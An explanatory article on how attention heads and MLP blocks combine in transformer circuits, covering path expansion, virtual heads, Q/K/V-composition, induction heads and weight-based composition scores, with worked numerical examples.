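# How attention heads and MLP blocks combine in transformer circuits, and the formal frameworks that describe it

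## What is a circuit in a transformer, and what is it made of?

Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a kind of neural network. A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions are good, but it doesn't produce a description of how the model makes them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that description from the weights and the values the model computes as it runs.

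Circuit analysis studies one behaviour of a model at a time, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analyst looks for the parts of the model that produce the behaviour and for what each part takes from earlier parts. Researchers first used this approach on image-recognition networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to transformers, and later work still uses the paper's vocabulary.

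### From token to prediction

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies it in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The last token is "to", and at that position the model has to predict "Mary".

The computation there begins with the embedding. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for the token "to" and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. (The lookup amounts to multiplying by a matrix W_E with one column per vocabulary token.) The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer then has two stages, an attention layer and an MLP block, which each add their output to the residual stream. At any depth, therefore, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the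 outputs of all earlier components.

Components can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it. On his blog Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage compares a transformer to a program for a very unusual machine, in which each layer is an instruction that can change the state only by adding an update to it. A component can still cancel something already in the stream by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

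A component "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds a vector back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different components can use different directions without interfering with one another. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

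Attention heads are the only components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. At the final "to", the heads that matter most for the answer put much of their attention weight on "Mary" and write a vector that favours that name into the residual stream at that position.

An MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) transforms the residual stream at each position separately. It multiplies the vector x_i at position i by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every entry of the product, and multiplies by an output matrix:

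m(x_i) = W_out · GeLU(W_in x_i)

GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Each entry in its output is one of the block's neurons. The block usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which is one reason to suspect superposition, where a space represents more properties than it has dimensions. Because of GeLU, no single matrix can replace the block. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress on them.

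After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. The correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

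The attention heads are necessary here because nothing about the current token, "to", makes "Mary" a likely next token. A model without layers would compute its logits by applying W_U W_E to the current token, so it could at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Real models also apply layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the vector before it enters each component. Analysts usually fold this step into the neighbouring weights, but this is an approximation because the amount of rescaling depends on the input.

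### Inside one attention head

Textbook accounts present an attention layer as one operation. The heads produce result vectors r¹, r², and so on; the layer stacks them into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, and that the product then falls apart into a sum:

[W_O¹ W_O² …] · [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

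The attention heads in a layer all read the same residual stream, none of them receives another's result, and their outputs add. This justifies studying a single head as a unit. Because the outputs add, a model can also be rewritten as a sum over the paths through it, which is called path expansion.

Each head does its work in three steps. It computes a value vector at every position, v_j = W_V x_j. It mixes the value vectors across positions, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Then it projects the mixture back into the residual stream, h(x)_i = W_O r_i. The table of numbers A is the attention pattern. Its row i holds the weights that position i gives to itself and to the positions before it; the weights sum to one, and later positions get zero. Elhage and colleagues write all three steps as one:

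h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

Here x is the table of residual-stream vectors, with one row for each token. In this formula, the tensor product ⊗ means that the two matrices act on different sides of the table. A mixes rows, which correspond to positions, while W_O W_V changes the vector within each row in the same way at every position. Because these operations don't interfere with each other, they can be applied in either order. In ordinary matrix notation, the formula is A x (W_O W_V)ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The LessWrong post *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer* derives the formula in smaller steps, though with its matrices in a different order.

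The pattern A has weights of its own behind it. The head computes a query W_Q x_i at the position that is looking and a key W_K x_j at each position that it might look at, and the dot product of the two is the attention score. That score equals x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. A softmax over each row of scores gives A. So the head's four weight matrices only ever act in two pairs:

- The QK circuit, given by W_QK, decides where the head attends.
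- The OV circuit, given by W_OV = W_O W_V, decides what the head copies from there and how it writes it.

Both combined matrices are as wide as the residual stream, but they have low rank because each factors through the head's own dimension, often 64 or 128. Wang and colleagues write W_QK as W_Q W_Kᵀ because they store the weights transposed, but the matrix is the same. The attention pattern A depends on x, so the head as a whole is not linear, but it is linear when A is held fixed.

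### A head over three tokens

Take the text "Dogs often bark" and a residual stream with only two dimensions. Let the first coordinate mark nouns and the second mark verbs, so that "Dogs" is (1, 0), "often" is (0, 0) and "bark" is (0, 1). The head has a single internal dimension. Its query is the verb coordinate and its key is 2.08 times the noun coordinate, which makes it a head with which a verb can find its noun. (The number 2.08 is the natural logarithm of 8, and serves only to give round results.)

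At "bark" the query is 1 and the keys of the three tokens are 2.08, 0 and 0, so these are also the scores. Exponentiating gives 8, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At "often" the query is 0, both available scores are 0, and the weight splits evenly. "Dogs" can attend only to itself. The attention pattern is:

| Attention from | to "Dogs" | to "often" | to "bark" |
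|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "often" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "bark" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the OV circuit copies the noun coordinate and drops the verb coordinate, so the values are 1, 0 and 0. At "bark" the mixture is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8, so the head writes (0.8, 0) and the stream there goes from (0, 1) to (0.8, 1). The vector at "bark" now contains the information that a noun came earlier, which a later component can use. Mixing first and copying afterwards gives the same answer, which is the independence that ⊗ expresses. The weighted average of the three original vectors is (0.8, 0.1), and dropping its verb coordinate leaves (0.8, 0).

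If the head instead writes the negative of what it found into the verb coordinate, the table above stays the same, but the output at "bark" becomes (0, −0.8), which erases most of the verb mark. Although there was no reason to look for a noun at "often", the copying head still added (0.5, 0) there, because the weights in a row must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing.

Training may not set the two circuits independently, even though they are separable in the algebra. A head that attends to names, for example, may well have an OV circuit that handles names. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained one set of features to capture jointly what attention moves and where, and another whose content they fixed without regard to the movement. The second set was harder to interpret and, over most of the range tested, reproduced the attention layer no better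 than the first or substantially worse. They concluded that what attention moves and where it goes are likely coupled, but described the work as preliminary.

### Circuits as graphs

In most current work, a "circuit" is a subset of the nodes and edges in a graph of the model that someone claims produces a behaviour. The nodes are the model's components, its input and its output. An edge runs from one node to a later one if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Every output stays in the residual stream as a term of a sum, so a head in layer 1 has edges to heads in layer 9 as well as layer 2. The QK and OV circuits are smaller, since each is a product of matrices inside one head.

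The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 attention heads. Some act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Others, at the final "to", attend to that second "John" and write a signal that changes the queries of a third group. The heads in this third group then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output. An edge in this graph represents a specific effect of one head on another, here a change to the second head's query.

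The analyst chooses what counts as a node, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) make explicit in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. At the coarsest level, each node is a whole attention layer or a whole MLP block. The most common choice is one level finer, where each attention head is a node but MLP blocks stay whole. At a finer level still, a node can be a single MLP neuron. A node can also be a feature, which is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The original work on image networks used features as nodes. The choice of node greatly changes the size of the search. The five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

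The number of edges grows even faster. Conmy and colleagues worked with about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and their algorithm kept 68 of them for a task on comparing years. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position and splits the edges entering each head into query, key and value edges. On one version of the Mary-and-John sentences, the resulting graph averages about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Meta's Llama-3-8B.

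One way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate one of its components. This means replacing the component's output with an uninformative value, usually zero or its average over a set of reference inputs, and then running the rest of the model. If the model does worse at the task, it was relying on the component's original output.

To patch a component, the experimenter replaces its output with its output on another input, such as a sentence with different names. The change in the model's output measures how much the prediction depends on information that differs between the two inputs and passes through that component.

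With ablation one can also run a circuit by itself: knock out everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives.

Researchers disagree about what a circuit has to achieve in such tests, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that the precise definition varies. Li and Subramani define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) requires it to be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, while *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, requires only that someone selected it to explain one. A circuit can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that normally do little took over the copying, so a head can be responsible for a behaviour even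 if the model can manage without it. Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads and no MLP blocks, because they left the MLP blocks running throughout. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are sufficient only if the MLP blocks still work.

### Three meanings of "composition"

Here, parts of a circuit compose when one uses another's output, as when the signal about the repeated "John" changes where a later head attends. Composition in this sense happens inside the network, and one can study it without asking whether the network's answers are right.

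In machine learning, the word more often refers to behaviour. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar pieces. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the example of someone who knows how to "jump" and how to do something "twice", and so can understand "jump twice". The survey *Toward Compositional Behavior* offers a working definition that can be tested using only a model's inputs and outputs. If the model gives correct outputs for the parts of an input, alone or in other combinations, it should give a correct output for the whole.

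Philosophers and linguists use a related word, compositionality, for the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Gaul conquered Caesar" have the same words but differ in meaning because the words are in a different order. This is a thesis about meaning, and its truth doesn't depend on transformers.

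A network with many heads that feed one another can still fail on a new combination of known words, such as "jump twice", so evidence of composition between parts is not evidence of compositional generalisation. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) studied both in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. They identified the circuit that a small transformer used to recombine known components into new structures, and checked it with ablations. They also described the circuit's operation as a program, and used that description to edit the model's activations and steer its behaviour in predictable ways.

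## How can one attention head feed another?

Heads in the same layer work independently, so a head can feed only heads in later layers. To find out what a second layer makes possible, Elhage and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer attention-only transformers, which have no MLP blocks. They also set aside biases and layer normalisation. With the attention patterns held fixed, every remaining step is linear, so the whole model can be multiplied out like a product of brackets in algebra.

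### Multiplying out one layer

Write the text as a table t with one row per position, where each row is all zeros except for a 1 at the entry for that position's token. A one-layer model embeds the tokens, adds the outputs of its heads to the stream, and unembeds the result. As a single operation on t, that is:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Id is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, so Id ⊗ W_E embeds each token without moving information between positions. The separate Id term in the middle bracket represents the residual stream, to which the heads add their outputs.

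Multiplying this out takes one rule about tensor products, (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD. The factors that act across positions multiply one another, and so do the factors that act on the vectors. The result is:

T = Id ⊗ (W_U W_E) + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The first formula has a factor for each layer, while the second has a term for each route from the tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call rewriting the first as the second "path expansion". They acknowledge that Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had already derived the same kind of sum for a different purpose in *Attention is not all you need* (2021).

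The first term is the direct path, which takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding, as in a model without layers. Every other term belongs to a single head and contains W_U W_OV^h W_E, a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary token. This table shows how the head's attending to a given token changes the logit of each possible next token. A second table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, gives the attention score between any two tokens.

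A head in a one-layer model thus relates the token it attends to, the current token and the next token. It stores each such triple in two separate tables, which causes errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One table connects "keep" with "in" and "at", and the other connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Because no entry covers all three words, the head also has to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models.

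They were careful not to overstate how much the expansion had explained. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. They compared understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

### Two layers, and heads that don't exist in the weights

A second layer adds one more bracket. Let A₁ and W_OV₁ belong to a head in the first layer and A₂ and W_OV₂ to a head in the second:

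T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ A₂ ⊗ W_OV₂) · (Id + Σ A₁ ⊗ W_OV₁) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out gives the direct path again, a term for each single head in either layer, and a new term for every pair of heads:

(A₂A₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV₂ W_OV₁ W_E)

With 12 heads in each layer, there is one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 pairs.

The term for a pair of heads has the same form as the term for a single head, with A₂A₁ replacing the attention pattern and W_OV₂W_OV₁ replacing the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. It describes the second head moving information that the first has already moved. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that the likeness to a single head depends on fixed attention patterns.

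The entry of A₂A₁ for positions i and j is Σ_k A₂,ik A₁,kj, which sums over every path from i back to j through an intermediate position k. If both heads attend to the previous token, the product attends two tokens back. If the first head attends to the subject of a clause and the second attends to the previous clause, the product attends to the subject of the previous clause. Each row of the product still sums to one, so it is a valid attention pattern. But a virtual head has no QK circuit or weights of its own, so retraining one real head would change every virtual head that includes it.

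Elhage and colleagues noticed that trained models often have heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and conjectured that virtual heads might already fill that role. They also conjectured that virtual heads might suit tasks that need little information, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person. A real head has its own attention pattern and dimensions, which is a lot of capacity for such a task. They did not support either conjecture with measurements.

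### Changing where the later head attends

An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values. The virtual head described by the pair term above accounts only for the values. To account for the queries and keys, one has to expand the attention scores as well.

Let e_i be the embedding at position i, and let m_i = Σ_k A₁,ik e_k be the mixture of embeddings that the first head collects there. After the first layer, the stream at i holds e_i + W_OV₁ m_i. (Other heads in the layer would add terms of the same kind.) The second head's score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_QK₂ x_j, and putting in the new stream vectors splits it into four parts:

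score(i, j) = e_iᵀ W_QK₂ e_j + (W_OV₁ m_i)ᵀ W_QK₂ e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK₂ W_OV₁ m_j + (W_OV₁ m_i)ᵀ W_QK₂ W_OV₁ m_j

The first part compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. In the second, the earlier head has changed the query (Q-composition). In the third, it has changed the key (K-composition), and in the fourth, both. Elhage and colleagues write each part in the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q describes how information moved on the query side, A_k how it moved on the key side, and W how the head compares the two.

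| Kind | The first head changes | Effect on the second head | Term (without W_E and W_U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | where it attends | A₁ ⊗ Id ⊗ (W_OV₁ᵀ W_QK₂) |
| K-composition | keys | where it attends | Id ⊗ A₁ ⊗ (W_QK₂ W_OV₁) |
| V-composition | values | what it moves | (A₂A₁) ⊗ (W_OV₂ W_OV₁) |

The first two rows are terms in an attention score, and the last is a term in the logits. This difference is why only V-composition produces a new head. In V-composition, the two heads' movements of information multiply into one, but a score must first go through the softmax. Because the resulting weights must sum to one, changing one key alters the weight on every position. No product of the two heads' matrices gives the resulting pattern. Freezing the patterns makes the model linear, but the first head's influence on where the second attends is then already inside A₂ and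 doesn't appear in the expansion of the logits.

### The induction head

The best-known use of K-composition is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the text A B C A, for example, the head should predict B at the last A. A special start token precedes the text, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues.

In the sequence A B … A, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes that token into the residual stream, using directions separate from those for the current token. The stream at B then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current-token information and its keys from the previous-token information, so the query at the last A matches the key at B.

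Suppose a match scores 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16, and everything else scores 0. Exponentiating gives 16 for the match and 1 for each of the other four positions, so the weights are:

| Token | Previous-token head writes | Score from the last A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | 0 | 0.05 |
| A | start | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | A | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.05 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.05 |

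The start token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. If the OV circuit copies the current token to the output, B's logit goes up by 0.8, A's by 0.1 and C's by 0.05.

The term responsible is Id ⊗ A₁ ⊗ W, where W = W_QK₂ W_OV₁. The query side has Id because the query uses the token at its own position, i. The key side has A₁, the previous-token pattern, because the key uses a token that the first head moved one position forward. This makes m_j the embedding of the token before j, so the term equals e_iᵀ W e_{j−1}. If W gives a high value for two identical tokens and a low one otherwise, the score is high exactly where the token before j matches the token at i.

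This is one term among many, so it doesn't necessarily determine the outcome. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) builds a similar toy example from repeated random vectors and points out that the weights in a real model must also suppress the competing terms.

A virtual head could not do this job, as *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, a 2024 paper on modified attention, notes. It could attend from the last A to the first A and pick up what an earlier head had collected there. But attention only runs backwards, so nothing at the first A can contain B, which comes after it. K-composition avoids the problem because the previous-token head writes information about A at B's own position. Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream, such as GPT-2, can also use a second algorithm, in which heads use those vectors as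 addresses.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account in two ways. First, they gave a two-layer model random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. Second, they examined the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves, for matching or copying, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and those of the induction heads were strongly positive for both. They had chosen these heads partly because their K-composition was large, but that alone doesn't make the eigenvalues positive, so the check was not circular. It was still not conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower some tokens' own logits.

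Training experiments also suggest that the mechanism needs two layers. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which uses a synthetic copying task, the model had no previous-token or induction heads at training step 120. By step 200, the loss had dropped, and the model had previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Single-layer models failed the task.

### Do the virtual heads matter?

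Path expansion lists the terms without giving their importance. Each virtual head might do little, yet the whole collection might do a lot. And one can't switch off a virtual head the way one can switch off a real one, because its output never appears separately in the model. Elhage and colleagues got round this by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
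2. Run it again with the saved patterns, but add nothing from the heads to the residual stream. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Save what each head would have added, which now depends only on the embeddings.
3. Run it with the saved patterns again, and add the outputs saved in step 2 instead of the heads' new ones. The logits now contain the direct path and all the single-head terms, but no virtual heads. Save the new outputs.
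4. Add the outputs saved in step 3. This brings in the pairs, and in a two-layer model it restores the full computation.

Each run yields a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The difference in loss between successive runs is the joint contribution of all paths of one length. In the small two-layer model that "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested, the virtual heads together had a fairly small effect. The paper recommends concentrating on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer.

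The test covers only V-composition, because the attention patterns stay frozen. In the A B C A example, actually removing the previous-token head would make all five scores 0, so the induction head would put a weight of 0.2 on each position. A's logit would then rise by 0.4, since A occurs twice, and B's by only 0.2. With frozen patterns, the induction head keeps its weight of 0.8 on B even when the previous-token head adds nothing to the stream. So we can't infer anything about Q- or K-composition from the small effect of virtual heads, and this same model relied on K-composition for its induction heads. Elhage and colleagues say that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- and K-composition.

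In real models, layer normalisation also makes it hard to compare virtual heads whose members come from different layers, because the amount of rescaling varies by layer.

### How many paths there are

At each layer, a path goes through one of the heads or skips the layer. For a model with L layers of H heads each, Dong and colleagues count C(L, l) · H^l paths that pass through exactly l heads. C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose the l layers, and H^l is the number of ways to choose one head in each.

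For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, that gives:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 (direct path) | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| Any number | 13¹², about 23 trillion |

These are paths in the expansion of the logits with the MLP blocks left out. The attention scores also have expansions. Even in the second layer, a single head's score has 169 terms, because the query side and the key side can each come from 13 sources, the embedding or any of the 12 earlier heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts each of the 9,504 pairs three times, once for each kind of composition, which gives 28,512 possible connections between heads to examine.

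Most of the 23 trillion paths are long, and over three-quarters go through 11 or 12 heads. These long paths may contribute little. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network of pure attention layers, without a residual stream and under a condition on the size of the weights, the vectors at all positions become identical extremely quickly as depth increases, because repeated averaging removes the differences between tokens. They concluded that networks with a residual stream depend heavily on their short paths and behave like a collection of shallow networks, and their experiments supported this. The paths aren't independent, though, because each head is part of many of them. MLP blocks also slow the loss of differences between tokens, so the theorem doesn't establish how long a path can be in a full transformer and still matter.

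### Induction in larger models

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads, whose basic building block is K-composition from a previous-token head. A 2022 follow-up connected these heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to use patterns in the preceding text without any change to its weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the follow-up's evidence primarily behavioural. In more recent experiments, researchers have intervened on the heads.

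*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on synthetic sequences that they had to learn to predict as they went along. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance level. The largest model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

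*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the earlier half of the circuit. Without eight or nine previous-token heads, accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B. Accuracy fell as the theory predicts, but these models rarely got the answer right even with the heads in place. In OLMoE, removing random heads also cut accuracy, to 1.3%, so much of the drop there may not be specific to previous-token heads.

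Circuits usually involve more than two heads, even in a small model. The induction circuit described in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that one previous-token head, number 11 in layer 4 counting from zero, has the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads. Wang then fed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Freezing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of that improvement. Wang had also used the weights alone to pick out a group of 30 heads that included those five, and freezing all 30 removed 94.7%. Freezing random groups of the same size and spread over layers removed a median of 1.9%. The other 25 heads in Wang's group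 have almost no effect when tested individually, so a search only for heads that behave like induction heads would miss them.

MLP blocks can also be part of the circuit. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with MLP blocks on random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. They cut the model's connections one at a time and measured how its predictions changed. When the training sequences came from enough different sources, the model formed an induction circuit in which the second attention layer got its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP block. Induction heads can work without this path through the MLP, and the attention-only expansion has no term for it.

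The type of composition also depends on the task. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A hidden position has no current token from which to build a query. A first-layer head therefore copies a neighbouring token into both the query at the hidden position and the key at the possible source, so the circuit uses Q- and K-composition together. In the notation above, the circuit needs a term A₁ ⊗ A₁ ⊗ W.

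In a large commercial model, the match may not be between identical tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method froze the attention patterns, so it could show that the model attended to "Sally" but not why. The new method splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

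It revealed the two expected steps, though in a less literal form. At the first "Sally", a set of heads copied over the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention was driven largely by a match between features for first names and features for titles that come before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", the queries of other heads matched keys for any name and, more specifically, for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

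That intervention covered roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, which fits the researchers' guess that later heads otherwise compensate. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue", two matches contributed separately to the same scores. One paired "Mary" with the token after "Mary", and the other paired aunt-or-uncle features on both sides. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a drastic simplification, and they left out the effect of position.

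The evidence on virtual heads in larger models is thinner. Elhage and colleagues expected that they might matter more there. Wang computed a V-composition score from the weights of GPT-2 small and found that 65% of head pairs have less V-composition than chance would produce and 25% have more. The six other models, the largest of them Pythia-6.9B, show the same imbalance. This fits the result from the two-layer model, but a quarter of 9,504 pairs is still more than 2,000 possible virtual heads, and the weights show only which heads can compose, not how much the model uses those connections. Kamath and colleagues avoided chains of heads because the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They placed features at every layer, so that each connection in their graphs crosses only one layer of attention. Their graphs therefore split a virtual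 head into several separate steps and don't measure its contribution as a unit.

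## How can composition between heads be measured from the weights?

If a later head is to use an earlier head's output, it must read from directions in the residual stream to which the earlier head writes. Both sets of directions are fixed by the weights, so one can compare them without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues did this with a composition score. They multiplied the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors:

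| Kind | Composition score |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | ‖W_QK₂ᵀ W_OV₁‖ / (‖W_QK₂‖ ‖W_OV₁‖) |
| K-composition | ‖W_QK₂ W_OV₁‖ / (‖W_QK₂‖ ‖W_OV₁‖) |
| V-composition | ‖W_OV₂ W_OV₁‖ / (‖W_OV₂‖ ‖W_OV₁‖) |

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It measures how much the matrix stretches vectors on average, with all directions equally likely. Dividing by the two separate norms prevents heads from scoring highly just because their weights are large. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

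### Two heads with one direction each

The simplest case has two heads whose matrices have rank one. Let the later head's QK matrix be abᵀ, so that it reads queries along the direction a and keys along b. Let the earlier head's OV matrix be uvᵀ, so that it reads along v and writes along u. All four are vectors of length one. The product for K-composition is:

abᵀ · uvᵀ = (b·u) avᵀ

Since avᵀ has norm 1, the score is |b·u|, the overlap between the direction the earlier head writes to and the direction the later head reads its keys from. For example, if u is (0.8, 0.6) and b is (1, 0), the score is 0.8, whatever a and v are.

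Two unrelated heads would usually still have a nonzero score, because random directions are rarely perpendicular. If b and u are random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that b lies along the first axis, which makes b·u the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The typical size of b·u is therefore 1/√d, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The same baseline holds for matrices of higher rank, because the squared norm of their product is a weighted sum of such squared overlaps.

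So a raw score of 0.036 is not evidence that training connected two heads. Elhage and colleagues measured the average score of random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from the raw scores. Most heads in their two-layer model composed much less than random matrices would.

### The error in the 2021 diagram

After the subtraction, Elhage and colleagues at first saw only one kind of composition in that model, the K-composition between its previous-token head and its induction heads. They later found that a bug in their software had affected the diagram.

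The software kept each large matrix as a product of thin ones, which is much faster. The K-composition product is then W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where the first two factors belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. To save more time, the software moved a factor from one end of the product to the other. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm.

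The order of multiplication matters for the rank-one heads in the example above. Swapping the two heads' matrices gives uvᵀ · abᵀ = (v·a) ubᵀ, which has norm |v·a| instead of |b·u|. The software moved only one of the thin factors, which gives bᵀu · vᵀa, so it returned |b·u| × |v·a|. If v is (1, 0) and a is (0, 1), the true score is still 0.8, but the software would have returned 0.

The faulty measure was high only if the later head's query also read from the directions that the earlier head read. An induction circuit meets this condition because the previous-token head and the induction head's query both read token identity. Because of the bug, the measure therefore detected induction but missed most other composition.

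In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model contained more composition than they had thought.

### Narrow channels in wide matrices

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 internal dimensions, so its matrices have rank 64. The singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into 64 components of rank one:

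W_OV = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each component reads along one direction and writes along another, like the small head above. The u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's, and the singular value s is the component's strength.

A connection that uses only one component barely changes the composition score. If two heads have components that are all equally strong and directions that are otherwise random, exactly aligning one direction that the earlier head writes with one that the later head reads raises the expected score only from 0.036 to 0.039. Even if all 64 directions were aligned, the score would be 0.125, because the numerator can equal the denominator only when both matrices put all their strength into one component.

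One could correct the scale by dividing instead by the largest norm that the product could have, given the two heads' singular values. To compute this norm, one sorts each head's singular values from largest to smallest, multiplies them in pairs, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. The score then reaches 1 when the two heads share the same directions and rank them in the same order of strength. But the single connection is still hard to detect, since it raises the score from 0.29 to 0.31.

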